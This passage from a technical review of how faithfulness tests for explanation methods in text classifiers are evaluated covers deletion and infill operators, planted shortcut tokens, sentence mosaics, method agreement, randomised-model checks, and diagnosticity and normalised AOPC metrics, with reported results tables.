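Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and check instead whether the verdict survives a change of operator. Their test works like sufficiency:

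1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. Either delete the other tokens or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, an operator they call retrieval infill. A blacklist excludes replacements that point to a label.
2. Compute how much of the prediction survives: (p_kept − p_empty) / (p_full − p_empty), where p_empty is the probability for an empty text.
3. Repeat the first two steps with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
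4. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

Chance would give a win rate of 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty count anything above 60% as faithful. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the increase over the empty text, and the win rate is 92%. Retrieval infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which gives 0.61. This preserves 39% of the increase, and the win rate is 68%.

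The infilled text has the right length but is not ordinary English, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that every operator creates inputs unlike the training data. Comparing the two operators shows how much a result depends on which one is used, but not which one is right.

They prompted seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to classify texts. For attributions, they used gradients and attention weights, with the attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. Averaging is simpler than attention rollout. The table gives attention's win rates under deletion first, then under retrieval infill. e-SNLI is SNLI with human-marked words.

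| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
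| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest gap between deletion and retrieval infill is 44 percentage points, for attention with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, and it reverses the ranking of the two attributions. Attention scored higher than gradients under deletion, 86.4% to 83.7%, but lower under retrieval infill, 42.6% to 83.4%.

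That case is exceptional. In a chart of selected results, Basu and Chakraborty describe deletion's win rate as 8 to 44 points higher on most of the short texts. In the full results, it is at least 8 points higher in only 6 of the 21 short-text cases, and the median gap is 1.7 points. On IMDB's long reviews, retrieval infill had the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review damages it so badly. Changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 results across the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence.

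The comparison with random tokens matters as much as the choice of operator. Across both attribution methods, 18 of the 56 deletion results had win rates below 50% against random tokens, and 14 of those 18 came from gradients. In one SST-2 sentence, gradients in Llama 3.1 selected "a" but not "gorgeous", "witty" or "seductive", and every random set did better. Half of the 18 win rates are within five percentage points of 50%, though, so many of these attributions may be about as good as random rather than worse.

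Some of the models were also poor classifiers. In a separate check of prompts, GPT-2 classified 52% of SST-2 sentences correctly with the standard prompt, which is close to guessing. Rewording the prompt raised attention's win rate from 43% to 73%, a larger shift than changing the operator caused in most cases.

#### LIME and Integrated Gradients on BERT

A smaller experiment applied the test to BERT and included LIME and Integrated Gradients. On SST-2, LIME's top tokens preserved 62% of the prediction and those of Integrated Gradients preserved 49%. On IMDB, both methods fell below 20%, while plain gradients preserved 52%. LIME beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin for 11.4% of the SST-2 sentences, and Integrated Gradients did so for none.

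That 0% is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 texts, no text can count as significant unless about 50 of them reach that minimum, so an explanation method that clearly beat random tokens on 40 texts (8%) would also have scored 0%.

#### Six other languages

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Attention's win rates ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%, and no model consistently had the highest. Under deletion in French, attention's win rate was 80.8% for Llama 3.1 and 15.8% for GPT-2. Win rates again depended on the operator. DeepSeek's in German fell from 43.2% with deletion to 12.0% with retrieval infill, and Llama 3.1's in Chinese fell from 49.1% to 37.3%.

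The way a model splits foreign words into pieces doesn't seem to explain the poor results, even though an attribution has to divide a word's importance among those pieces. GPT-2 needs 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, compared with only 1.8 times for French, yet its win rate for Hindi was still 65.4%.

The datasets also differ in content, so Basu and Chakraborty translated 200 English SST-2 sentences into French and German as a control. GPT-2's win rate was higher on the translations than on the original dataset in French (37.6% against 15.8%), but lower in German (34.1% against 52.4%). They therefore attribute the results to the combination of model, language, dataset and operator, and don't rank languages by how faithful their explanations are.

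The ICE paper recommends reporting at least two operators and treating any gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. ICE takes about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one graphics card, whereas the paper estimates that fine-tuning for F-Fidelity takes hours. According to the paper, F-Fidelity measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood damaged text, while ICE measures how faithful it is for the model as deployed.

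### LIME and fluent replacements

LIME has the same problem before any test begins, because it fits its explanation to copies of the text with random words missing. The problem is worst for tasks such as CoLA, in which a classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Deleting random words makes almost any sentence ungrammatical, so the copies provide little evidence of which word caused the original error.

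In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the altered copies. For each copy, their method first fixes which words to keep. The language model must leave those words unchanged and fill the other positions so that the sentence reads naturally. Half of the 20 copies are meant to preserve the classifier's label, and the other half are meant to change it. The rest of the method follows LIME, except that a copy's weight depends on its similarity to the original in meaning as well as wording.

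Mihaila and colleagues compared it with other methods on SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These scores measure plausibility. Each is the probability that a word human annotators marked as important ranks above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mihaila and colleagues call the result explanation fidelity, but they report no deletion test or other measure of what the classifier used. Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between their win rates and agreement with human-marked words on e-SNLI.

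LIME-LLM could also agree with people for reasons unrelated to the classifier. It masks words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and its developers refined the prompts using examples of the words a person would mark. The scores may therefore partly reflect which words the language model treats as important. An SST-2 sentence has about 19 tokens, so 20 copies are barely enough to estimate a separate effect for each token.

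LIME's scores in the table are also suspicious because its 0.255 on CoLA is far below chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would raise that score to about 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's. On HateXplain, reversal would give 0.664, again the best score in the column. LIME may have scored the words for the wrong class. The CoLA test contained only ungrammatical sentences, so scores for "grammatical" would have the wrong sign throughout. SST-2 had equal numbers of both classes, so the same mistake would cancel out and leave a score near 0.5, which is what LIME got. The published figures can't confirm this explanation, but they make LIME a doubtful baseline for measuring the improvement.

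The comparison between LIME-LLM and Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on LIME, and it is close. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, Integrated Gradients did better on SST-2, scoring 0.483 to LIME-LLM's 0.425, and slightly better on HateXplain. The tests used only 50 texts per dataset, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. When the language model writing the copies was GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM's main score on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578, below that of Integrated Gradients.

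## From 2021: Checks that do not rely on deletion

ROAR, ICE and the other repaired tests still remove words. Other researchers looked for checks that leave the words in place. They planted words that a classifier was certain to rely on, joined sentences of different classes, compared explanation methods with one another, or changed the classifier and checked whether the explanation changed too.

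### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up tokens to training texts so that the tokens gave away the label. They used three such shortcuts:

- **Single token:** a text with the token #0 has label 0, and a text with #1 has label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
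- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the label matches whichever comes first.

They sampled real texts from SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not, inserted the tokens at random positions, and added the modified texts to the original dataset, making it 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single shortcut tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on each dataset.

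On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. The shortcut tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, so a faithful attribution should rank them first. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of shortcut tokens among the top one or two ranked tokens. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets.

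| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, best reference input | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

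Gradient length, the unsigned size of a token's gradient vector, did best on BERT and worst on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. LIME matched or beat the best version of Integrated Gradients on all nine BERT datasets, but the two were about level on the LSTM. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the model, and a method's success with a single token is a poor predictor of its success with two.

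Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For Integrated Gradients, the best reference input was a text of mask tokens on BERT and zero embeddings on the LSTM. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With zero embeddings on BERT, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision as a single gradient multiplied by the input. This may be because BERT first rescales every embedding to a standard size, so a halved embedding has the same effect as the full one. LIME's precision on BERT for ordered pairs in IMDB reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, then only to 0.71 with 3,000.

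Precision may also favour unsigned scores. In an ordered pair, the first token could count towards the prediction and the second against it. A signed method would then correctly rank the second token low, but this would halve its precision.

A more basic objection is that classifiers may not normally work through shortcuts like these. A made-up token that settles the label every time is a much cleaner signal than "great" or "dull", which a classifier has to weigh against other words. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) adds that the test supplies the right answer only for the few inserted tokens, not for the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues defend the test by noting that similar shortcuts occur naturally. BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The test is therefore most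 useful to someone looking for such shortcuts, and is weaker evidence about ordinary reviews. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Sentence mosaics

Joining real sentences from different classes avoids made-up tokens. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from newsgroup posts, joined them ten at a time, and used a classifier to predict a topic for each resulting document. An explanation method scored a hit if its top word came from a post on that topic. Across five networks, a variant of LIME that samples short runs of up to six words had hit rates of 83% to 89%, compared with 60% to 89% for Integrated Gradients and about 20% for random choice.

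The order of the two methods reversed on verb-number prediction, the task that Abnar and Zuidema later used to test rollout. Here, the word ranked highest by an explanation should have been the verb's subject. Integrated Gradients found the subject in 78% to 90% of the correct predictions. The LIME variant found it in 62% to 67%, about as often as always choosing the last word before the verb would. Poerner and colleagues had expected the LIME variant to do worse on this task, because its six-word samples cannot reveal a connection between words further apart.

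Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, extended the idea from the top word to the whole attribution. They built mosaics in which half the sentences belonged to a target class and the rest to other classes, in random order, with BERT's separator token between them. They used only sentences that the classifier labelled correctly on their own. Positive scores should fall on the target sentences and negative scores on the others:

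TextFocus = R / (R + W)

R is the total size of the scores with the right sign for their sentence, and W is the total size of those with the wrong sign. Both totals use scores divided by sentence length, so that long sentences don't dominate. Suppose a mosaic joins "brilliant acting" and "dull plot", and the target class is positive. If an attribution gives "brilliant" 0.4, "acting" −0.1, "dull" −0.1 and "plot" 0.2, only "brilliant" and "dull" have the right signs. Both sentences have two words, so the lengths cancel out and the score is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, compared with 0.5 for chance.

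Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDB and Emotion, a set of tweets sorted into six emotions. Each mosaic contained four sentences for SST-2 and Emotion, but only two reviews for IMDB because DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
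| Gradient | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients did best overall, although LIME was ahead on IMDB. Integrated Gradients also did well with every reference input tested, whereas the choice of reference input had mattered a great deal on BERT's planted shortcuts. Gradient SHAP's score is puzzling, because it estimates nearly the same quantity as Integrated Gradients, using random points along the path. Too few points or a software fault might explain the score.

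Plain gradients ranked first on BERT's shortcuts but performed at chance here, and much of the drop is probably due to how the gradient vector was turned into one score. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the vector's numbers. When Bastings and colleagues had earlier done the same, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46.

Neither mosaic study included attention rollout, but its result on a two-class task can be worked out from the formula. Rollout's scores are never negative and are the same for both classes. If 70% of the total fell on the positive sentences, after adjusting for length, rollout would score 0.7 with "positive" as the target and 0.3 with "negative". Mariotti and colleagues scored each mosaic for every target class, so rollout would average exactly 0.5 however well it found the influential words.

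The test assumes that the classifier treats the parts of a mosaic separately. A transformer mixes information across the whole input, so a sentence could change the effect of its neighbours. Mariotti and colleagues repeated one sentence several times within a mosaic and found that its tokens kept nearly the same ranking wherever it appeared. They also found that swapping the order of sentences from different classes made no significant difference. These checks make it unlikely that position matters much, but they don't rule out interaction, since a positive sentence could affect a negative one equally whether it comes before or after it.

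Scoring with mosaics also relies on each sentence's label to indicate which class its words support. But a positive review can contain criticism, and a negative one can contain "spielberg", which Wang and Culotta's classifier counted as a positive word. A faithful attribution would give "spielberg" a positive score and be marked wrong for it. Even a perfect method might therefore score below 1, by an unknown amount. Poerner and colleagues accept this limitation of their test, and consider the scores safer for comparing methods than for judging any one of them. Although the sentences stay intact, the joined text is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

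### Agreement between explanation methods

Another approach is to test whether several methods agree. Jain and Wallace had used weak correlation with other scores as evidence against attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues applied the same standard to the other methods in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), which extended their 2021 paper *Order in the Court*. They explained the predictions of DistilBERT and a recurrent network on 500 texts from each of five datasets, and used Kendall's τ to compare the methods' rankings. MNLI is a sentence-pair task like SNLI, and Quora asks whether two questions are duplicates. The table gives the 2022 results for DistilBERT.

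| Pair of methods | SST-2 | IMDB | SNLI | MNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.286 | 0.105 | 0.153 | 0.179 | 0.141 |
| LIME and attention rollout | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.143 | 0.268 | 0.162 |
| Integrated Gradients and attention rollout | 0.051 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.189 | 0.057 |

If ties are ignored, a τ of 0.286 means that two methods put a random pair of tokens in the same order 64% of the time. A τ of 0.051 means they do so 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the 2021 study, attention rollout was no more of an outlier than the other methods. On DistilBERT, its average correlation with them was 0.156, while their average correlation with each other was 0.093. The methods that don't use attention agreed more on the recurrent network, where their average correlation was 0.35.

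Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise in LIME. Neely and colleagues used 250 copies per text in 2021 and 1,000 in 2022. On the recurrent network, the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients for IMDB reviews rose from 0.25 to 0.65. But they also switched LIME software, and the same correlation for SST-2 fell from 0.62 to 0.50, so the number of copies can't explain all the changes.

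Neely and colleagues argue that these correlations are weak evidence about whether a method is faithful. Methods can disagree and all be faithful if several rankings are equally valid. If each prediction has only one correct ranking, at most one of the disagreeing methods can be right, but the correlations don't show which. High agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, since related calculations can share an error. On DistilBERT, Gradient SHAP, which is based on Integrated Gradients, had the highest correlations with it, 0.39 to 0.55.

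Jukić and colleagues reply that rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement. They imagine two attributions for "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 in one and 0.80 in the other, but they rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Of the 21 word pairs, 6 are in the same order and 15 are reversed, so Kendall's τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99.

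For a deletion test that removes only the top few words, Pearson's correlation is more relevant. Switching to it raised the average agreement on DistilBERT from 0.15–0.18 to 0.28–0.36, depending on the dataset, which is still weak. Jukić and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with three related methods, and left out LIME because of its computing time. Neely and colleagues had also tried Pearson's correlation and reported results similar to those with τ.

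Jukić and colleagues still see agreement as useful evidence alongside other tests, because they hold that a trained model has only one correct ranking for each decision. That premise is doubtful, since the contribution of "good" in "not good" was −1.5 or +2 depending on the texts compared, and both figures correctly described the same network. Two different attributions can therefore both be partly right, as answers to different questions about the model.

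Their results suggest that redundant evidence makes this common. On SST-2, agreement was 0.24 for texts the models learned easily and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains many words that would each justify the prediction, so small changes barely move the probability and the methods have little to measure. When they trained the models to keep each token's internal vector close to its original embedding, agreement on DistilBERT's SST-2 predictions rose from 0.28 to 0.60 with almost no loss of performance.

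Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. But the human check measures plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using as a test of faithfulness.

### Randomised models

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2018 by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Several gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, still produced heatmaps that resembled the originals.

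*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) extended randomisation tests to text, using BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four datasets. The first test compared two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top of the transformer. They gave the same answer for 88% to 98% of texts, so their explanations should have matched. The second test compared a trained classifier with an "untrained" one, whose explanations should have been different.

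The study compared the top 25% of tokens in each pair of rankings. The overlap score is the percentage of tokens in either list that appear in both. Identical lists score 100, and unrelated lists would score about 14. KernelSHAP, like LIME, uses predictions on copies of the text with words missing.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |
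| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |

Only KernelSHAP behaved roughly as expected. Under Integrated Gradients, an overlap of 56 means the two trained classifiers shared about 72% of their top tokens, and swapping in an untrained classifier hardly reduced this. Both trained classifiers predicted "positive" for a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", but their plain-gradient explanations shared only "at" and "yarn" among the top six tokens.

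The study also ran a deletion test on the untrained classifiers. With BERT on SST-2, changing the label required removing 43% of the tokens in the order given by Integrated Gradients, 26% in the order given by KernelSHAP and 49% in random order. An untrained network still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful explanation should find those words, so beating random order on an untrained model need not be a failure, although the study counts it as one. The result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

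The comparison between trained classifiers has a similar weakness. Two classifiers can give the same answer for different reasons, particularly when a review contains several words of praise. If one relies on "great" and the other on "wonderful", their explanations should differ.

The "untrained" classifiers were also only partly random, because the study randomised the layers on top and kept the trained transformer underneath. That transformer had already learned to distinguish words that matter for the task, so some overlap with the original explanation is reasonable. For these comparisons, the study also reduced each token's Integrated Gradients scores to a vector length, which discards their signs.

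Keeping the scores' signs makes a large difference. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised a BERT classifier for SST-2 layer by layer from the top, and summed each token's signed scores as usual. The typical similarity between the original and new attributions fell to about zero, so Integrated Gradients passed, though they checked only ten texts. They attribute its failure on images to the multiplication by the input, which copies the picture's outlines into the heatmap whatever the weights are. A token's embedding has no such outline, and its positive and negative scores largely cancel when summed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) likewise reports that Integrated Gradients passes once testers compare signed scores, and argues that methods can fail these tests for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights.

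The closest evidence on attention rollout comes from images. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a variant of rollout that also uses gradients. After full randomisation, the variant's heatmap stayed almost the same by cosine similarity, but its ranking of the image regions became less similar. By cosine similarity, Integrated Gradients changed the most of the methods tested. The ranking is the better guide because smooth heatmaps without negative values always look alike by cosine similarity, and deletion tests also use the ranking.

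LIME should pass almost automatically, because it computes its scores only from the classifier's outputs. The test is easy to pass, since even a method that scored words at random would give a different explanation each time the model changed.

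## From 2022: Testing the metrics themselves

Randomisation and planted shortcuts can expose a bad explanation method, but most comparisons still rely on metrics that remove words, such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In 2022, researchers began to test those metrics. They checked how often the metrics disagree and whether a score means the same thing for two classifiers. They also searched directly for the ranking of words that scores best.

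### Opposite verdicts on one prediction

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), Chan, Kong and Liang give an example of two metrics conflicting. They explained a classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" in four ways, then ranked the attributions by each metric.

| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision-flip fraction |
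|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradients | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

LIME is the best of the four by one metric and the worst by the other, and word omission is the reverse. Redundant words can cause this kind of conflict. In a review with several words of praise, an explanation needs to rank only one of them first for good sufficiency, but deleting words in ranked order flips the label early only if all of them are near the top.

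### Diagnosticity

To decide which metric to trust, Chan and colleagues proposed a measure they call diagnosticity. For two attributions u and v of the same prediction,

diagnosticity = the probability that the metric scores u better than v, given that u is more faithful than v

Nobody knows for certain which of two attributions is more faithful, so the researchers built pairs in which it seemed safe to assume that one was. In each pair, u came from an explanation method (LIME, word omission, plain gradients or Integrated Gradients) and v was a list of random numbers. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (SST, IMDB and AG News) and two classifiers (BERT and a convolutional network).

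| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Decision-flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Label flip after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Correlation compares the tokens' scores with the probabilities recorded as the tokens are removed one by one, and monotonicity makes the same comparison as they are added back. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest diagnosticity on average and need only five runs.

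The 8.1% in the last row counts ties as failures, so random attributions didn't win all of the other 92% of comparisons. Removing a single token rarely changes the label, so the metric usually gives both attributions the same score. The decision-flip fraction also loses some comparisons to ties, because it gives the worst score to every attribution of a text whose label never flips.

#### Whether real attributions beat random ones

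The method assumes that a real attribution is almost always more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues argue that this is very likely, since explanation methods draw on the model's behaviour and random numbers don't. They also prove that if the chance of a random attribution being more faithful than the real one is below ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε. But the errors for two metrics could go in opposite directions, so the gap of almost 10 points between comprehensiveness and correlation on BERT is only guaranteed to be real if ε is below about 5%.

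Other results make such a small ε doubtful. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion in one of Arras and colleagues' two tests, and about a third of Basu and Chakraborty's deletion results had win rates below 50% against random tokens. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) measured diagnosticity with five explanation methods on four datasets and found averages of 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Random attributions therefore did at least as well as real ones in more than 60% of comparisons. Integrated Gradients scored only slightly above average, at 0.428 and 0.368.

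These figures could mean either that the metrics often fail to identify the better attribution or that many of the real attributions were no better than random. Diagnosticity can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that the real attributions are better than random ones.

The studies' diagnosticity scores also differ more than they should if diagnosticity were a fixed property of a metric. For comprehensiveness with BERT on SST, Chan and colleagues got 75% and Zhao and Aletras got 41%. Zhao and Aletras set negative values of the metric to zero, which can create ties. They also left out LIME and word omission, which work by altering the text and so resemble the metric being validated. Including them, as Chan and colleagues did, probably raises the diagnosticity of any metric that removes words.

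Comparison with random numbers is also an easy test, and a metric could pass it yet still be unable to separate a good attribution from a mediocre one. Nguyen's experiment, which replaced a few of the top words in good explanations with random ones, was a harder test of this kind.

### Soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Zhao and Aletras thought part of the problem was removing tokens on an all-or-nothing basis, which produces out-of-distribution inputs and ignores how an attribution divides weight among its top tokens.

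Their soft metrics erase part of every token instead. Each token has a score a between 0 and 1, and the tester randomly sets some of the numbers in its embedding to zero:

- For soft comprehensiveness, each number survives with probability 1 − a, so high-scored tokens lose the most.
- For soft sufficiency, each number survives with probability a, so high-scored tokens lose the least.

The tester then records the change in the predicted probability and scales it by the change for a text in which every embedding is zero. The tester does not have to choose how many top tokens to remove. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462, still below one half, for sufficiency. The soft version did better in 16 of 18 comparisons by method or dataset, with the exceptions of soft comprehensiveness on MultiRC and soft sufficiency on AG News.

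The soft metrics have a weakness that the ordinary ones lack, because they depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one attribution gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings are identical, but soft comprehensiveness erases 75% of the text's embeddings on average under the first and 25% under the second. The first will usually look more faithful only because it erases more of the text.

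One of Zhao and Aletras's examples raises this suspicion. In a news report about an Olympic softball match, Integrated Gradients gave the tokens very similar scores. Ordinary comprehensiveness barely distinguished it from a random attribution (0.186 against 0.194), whereas soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for the random one. Zhao and Aletras count this in favour of the soft metric, but a ranking based on nearly equal scores contains little information, so such a large gap more likely reflects how much text each attribution erased.

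### Comparing scores across classifiers

Some researchers have applied one explanation method to two classifiers and called the one that scores higher on these metrics more interpretable. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show why this is unsafe in *Robust Infidelity*. They explained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with Integrated Gradients and replaced the top-scored tokens with an "unknown" token, one at a time, until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average decision-flip fraction, so higher is better.

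| | SST-2 | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1 score, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Label never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

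The two classifiers are almost equally accurate at detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity on this task is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last two rows explain most of the gap. RoBERTa kept its original label for 86% of the comments no matter how many tokens were masked, and each of those comments gets the worst possible score regardless of the attribution.

About 91% of these comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged prediction is arguably correct. Crothers and colleagues compare masking to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a small change to a text to fool a classifier. In one AG News headline, either masking "vote" or replacing it with "election" changed BERT's prediction from world news to business. Resisting such changes lowers a classifier's fidelity score.

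Probabilities can also move in unexpected directions once several words are masked. In a positive review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%, but masking two more words raised it to 95%. The top three words mattered most, but the label never flipped.

Training can greatly change fidelity even when the explanation method stays the same. Crothers and colleagues retrained the classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts, using four kinds of attack. RoBERTa's fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments texts rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack. On SST-2, it stayed between 42.0 and 49.2. They propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking", and advise using it to compare explanations of the same classifier but not to compare classifiers.

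### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues trace part of the problem to the range of scores each model can reach. They compare two linear classifiers with four inputs each, one with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The weights are the true contributions, so using them as the attribution is perfectly faithful for both classifiers. This attribution gets an AOPC of 0.75 on the first classifier and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mostly on one input and its output falls sooner as inputs are deleted.

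Interactions between words have a larger effect. Suppose a classifier adds 0.7 to its output if a text contains "great" or "wonderful", and 0.3 if it contains "funny" or "clever", with nothing extra for having both words of a pair. For a text with all four words, the AOPC must lie between 0.325 and 0.600. If the classifier instead adds each amount only when both words of the pair are present, the range is 0.650 to 0.925. The worst possible ranking for the second classifier therefore scores higher than the best possible ranking for the first.

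Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of the tokens can reach for that classifier and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For "dull plot brilliant acting", the limits are 0.098 and 0.568.

| Removal order | AOPC | Normalised AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant, acting, plot, dull | 0.568 | 1.00 |
| brilliant, dull, acting, plot | 0.395 | 0.63 |
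| plot, acting, brilliant, dull | 0.302 | 0.43 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 0.287 | 0.40 |
| dull, plot, acting, brilliant | 0.098 | 0.00 |

#### Finding the limits

An exact calculation tries every order of the tokens. Twelve tokens have about 479 million orders, although these produce only 4,096 different shortened texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one token at a time and keeps only the best B partial orders. For N tokens, the number of classifier runs grows in proportion to B × N². With B = 5 and BERT on one graphics card, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512.

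A beam of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets, but AG News required 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these news items matter only in combination, so a narrow search discards the right order before its benefit appears. For a typical item of 37 words, the formula gives about 1.4 million runs for each limit.

#### Effects on rankings

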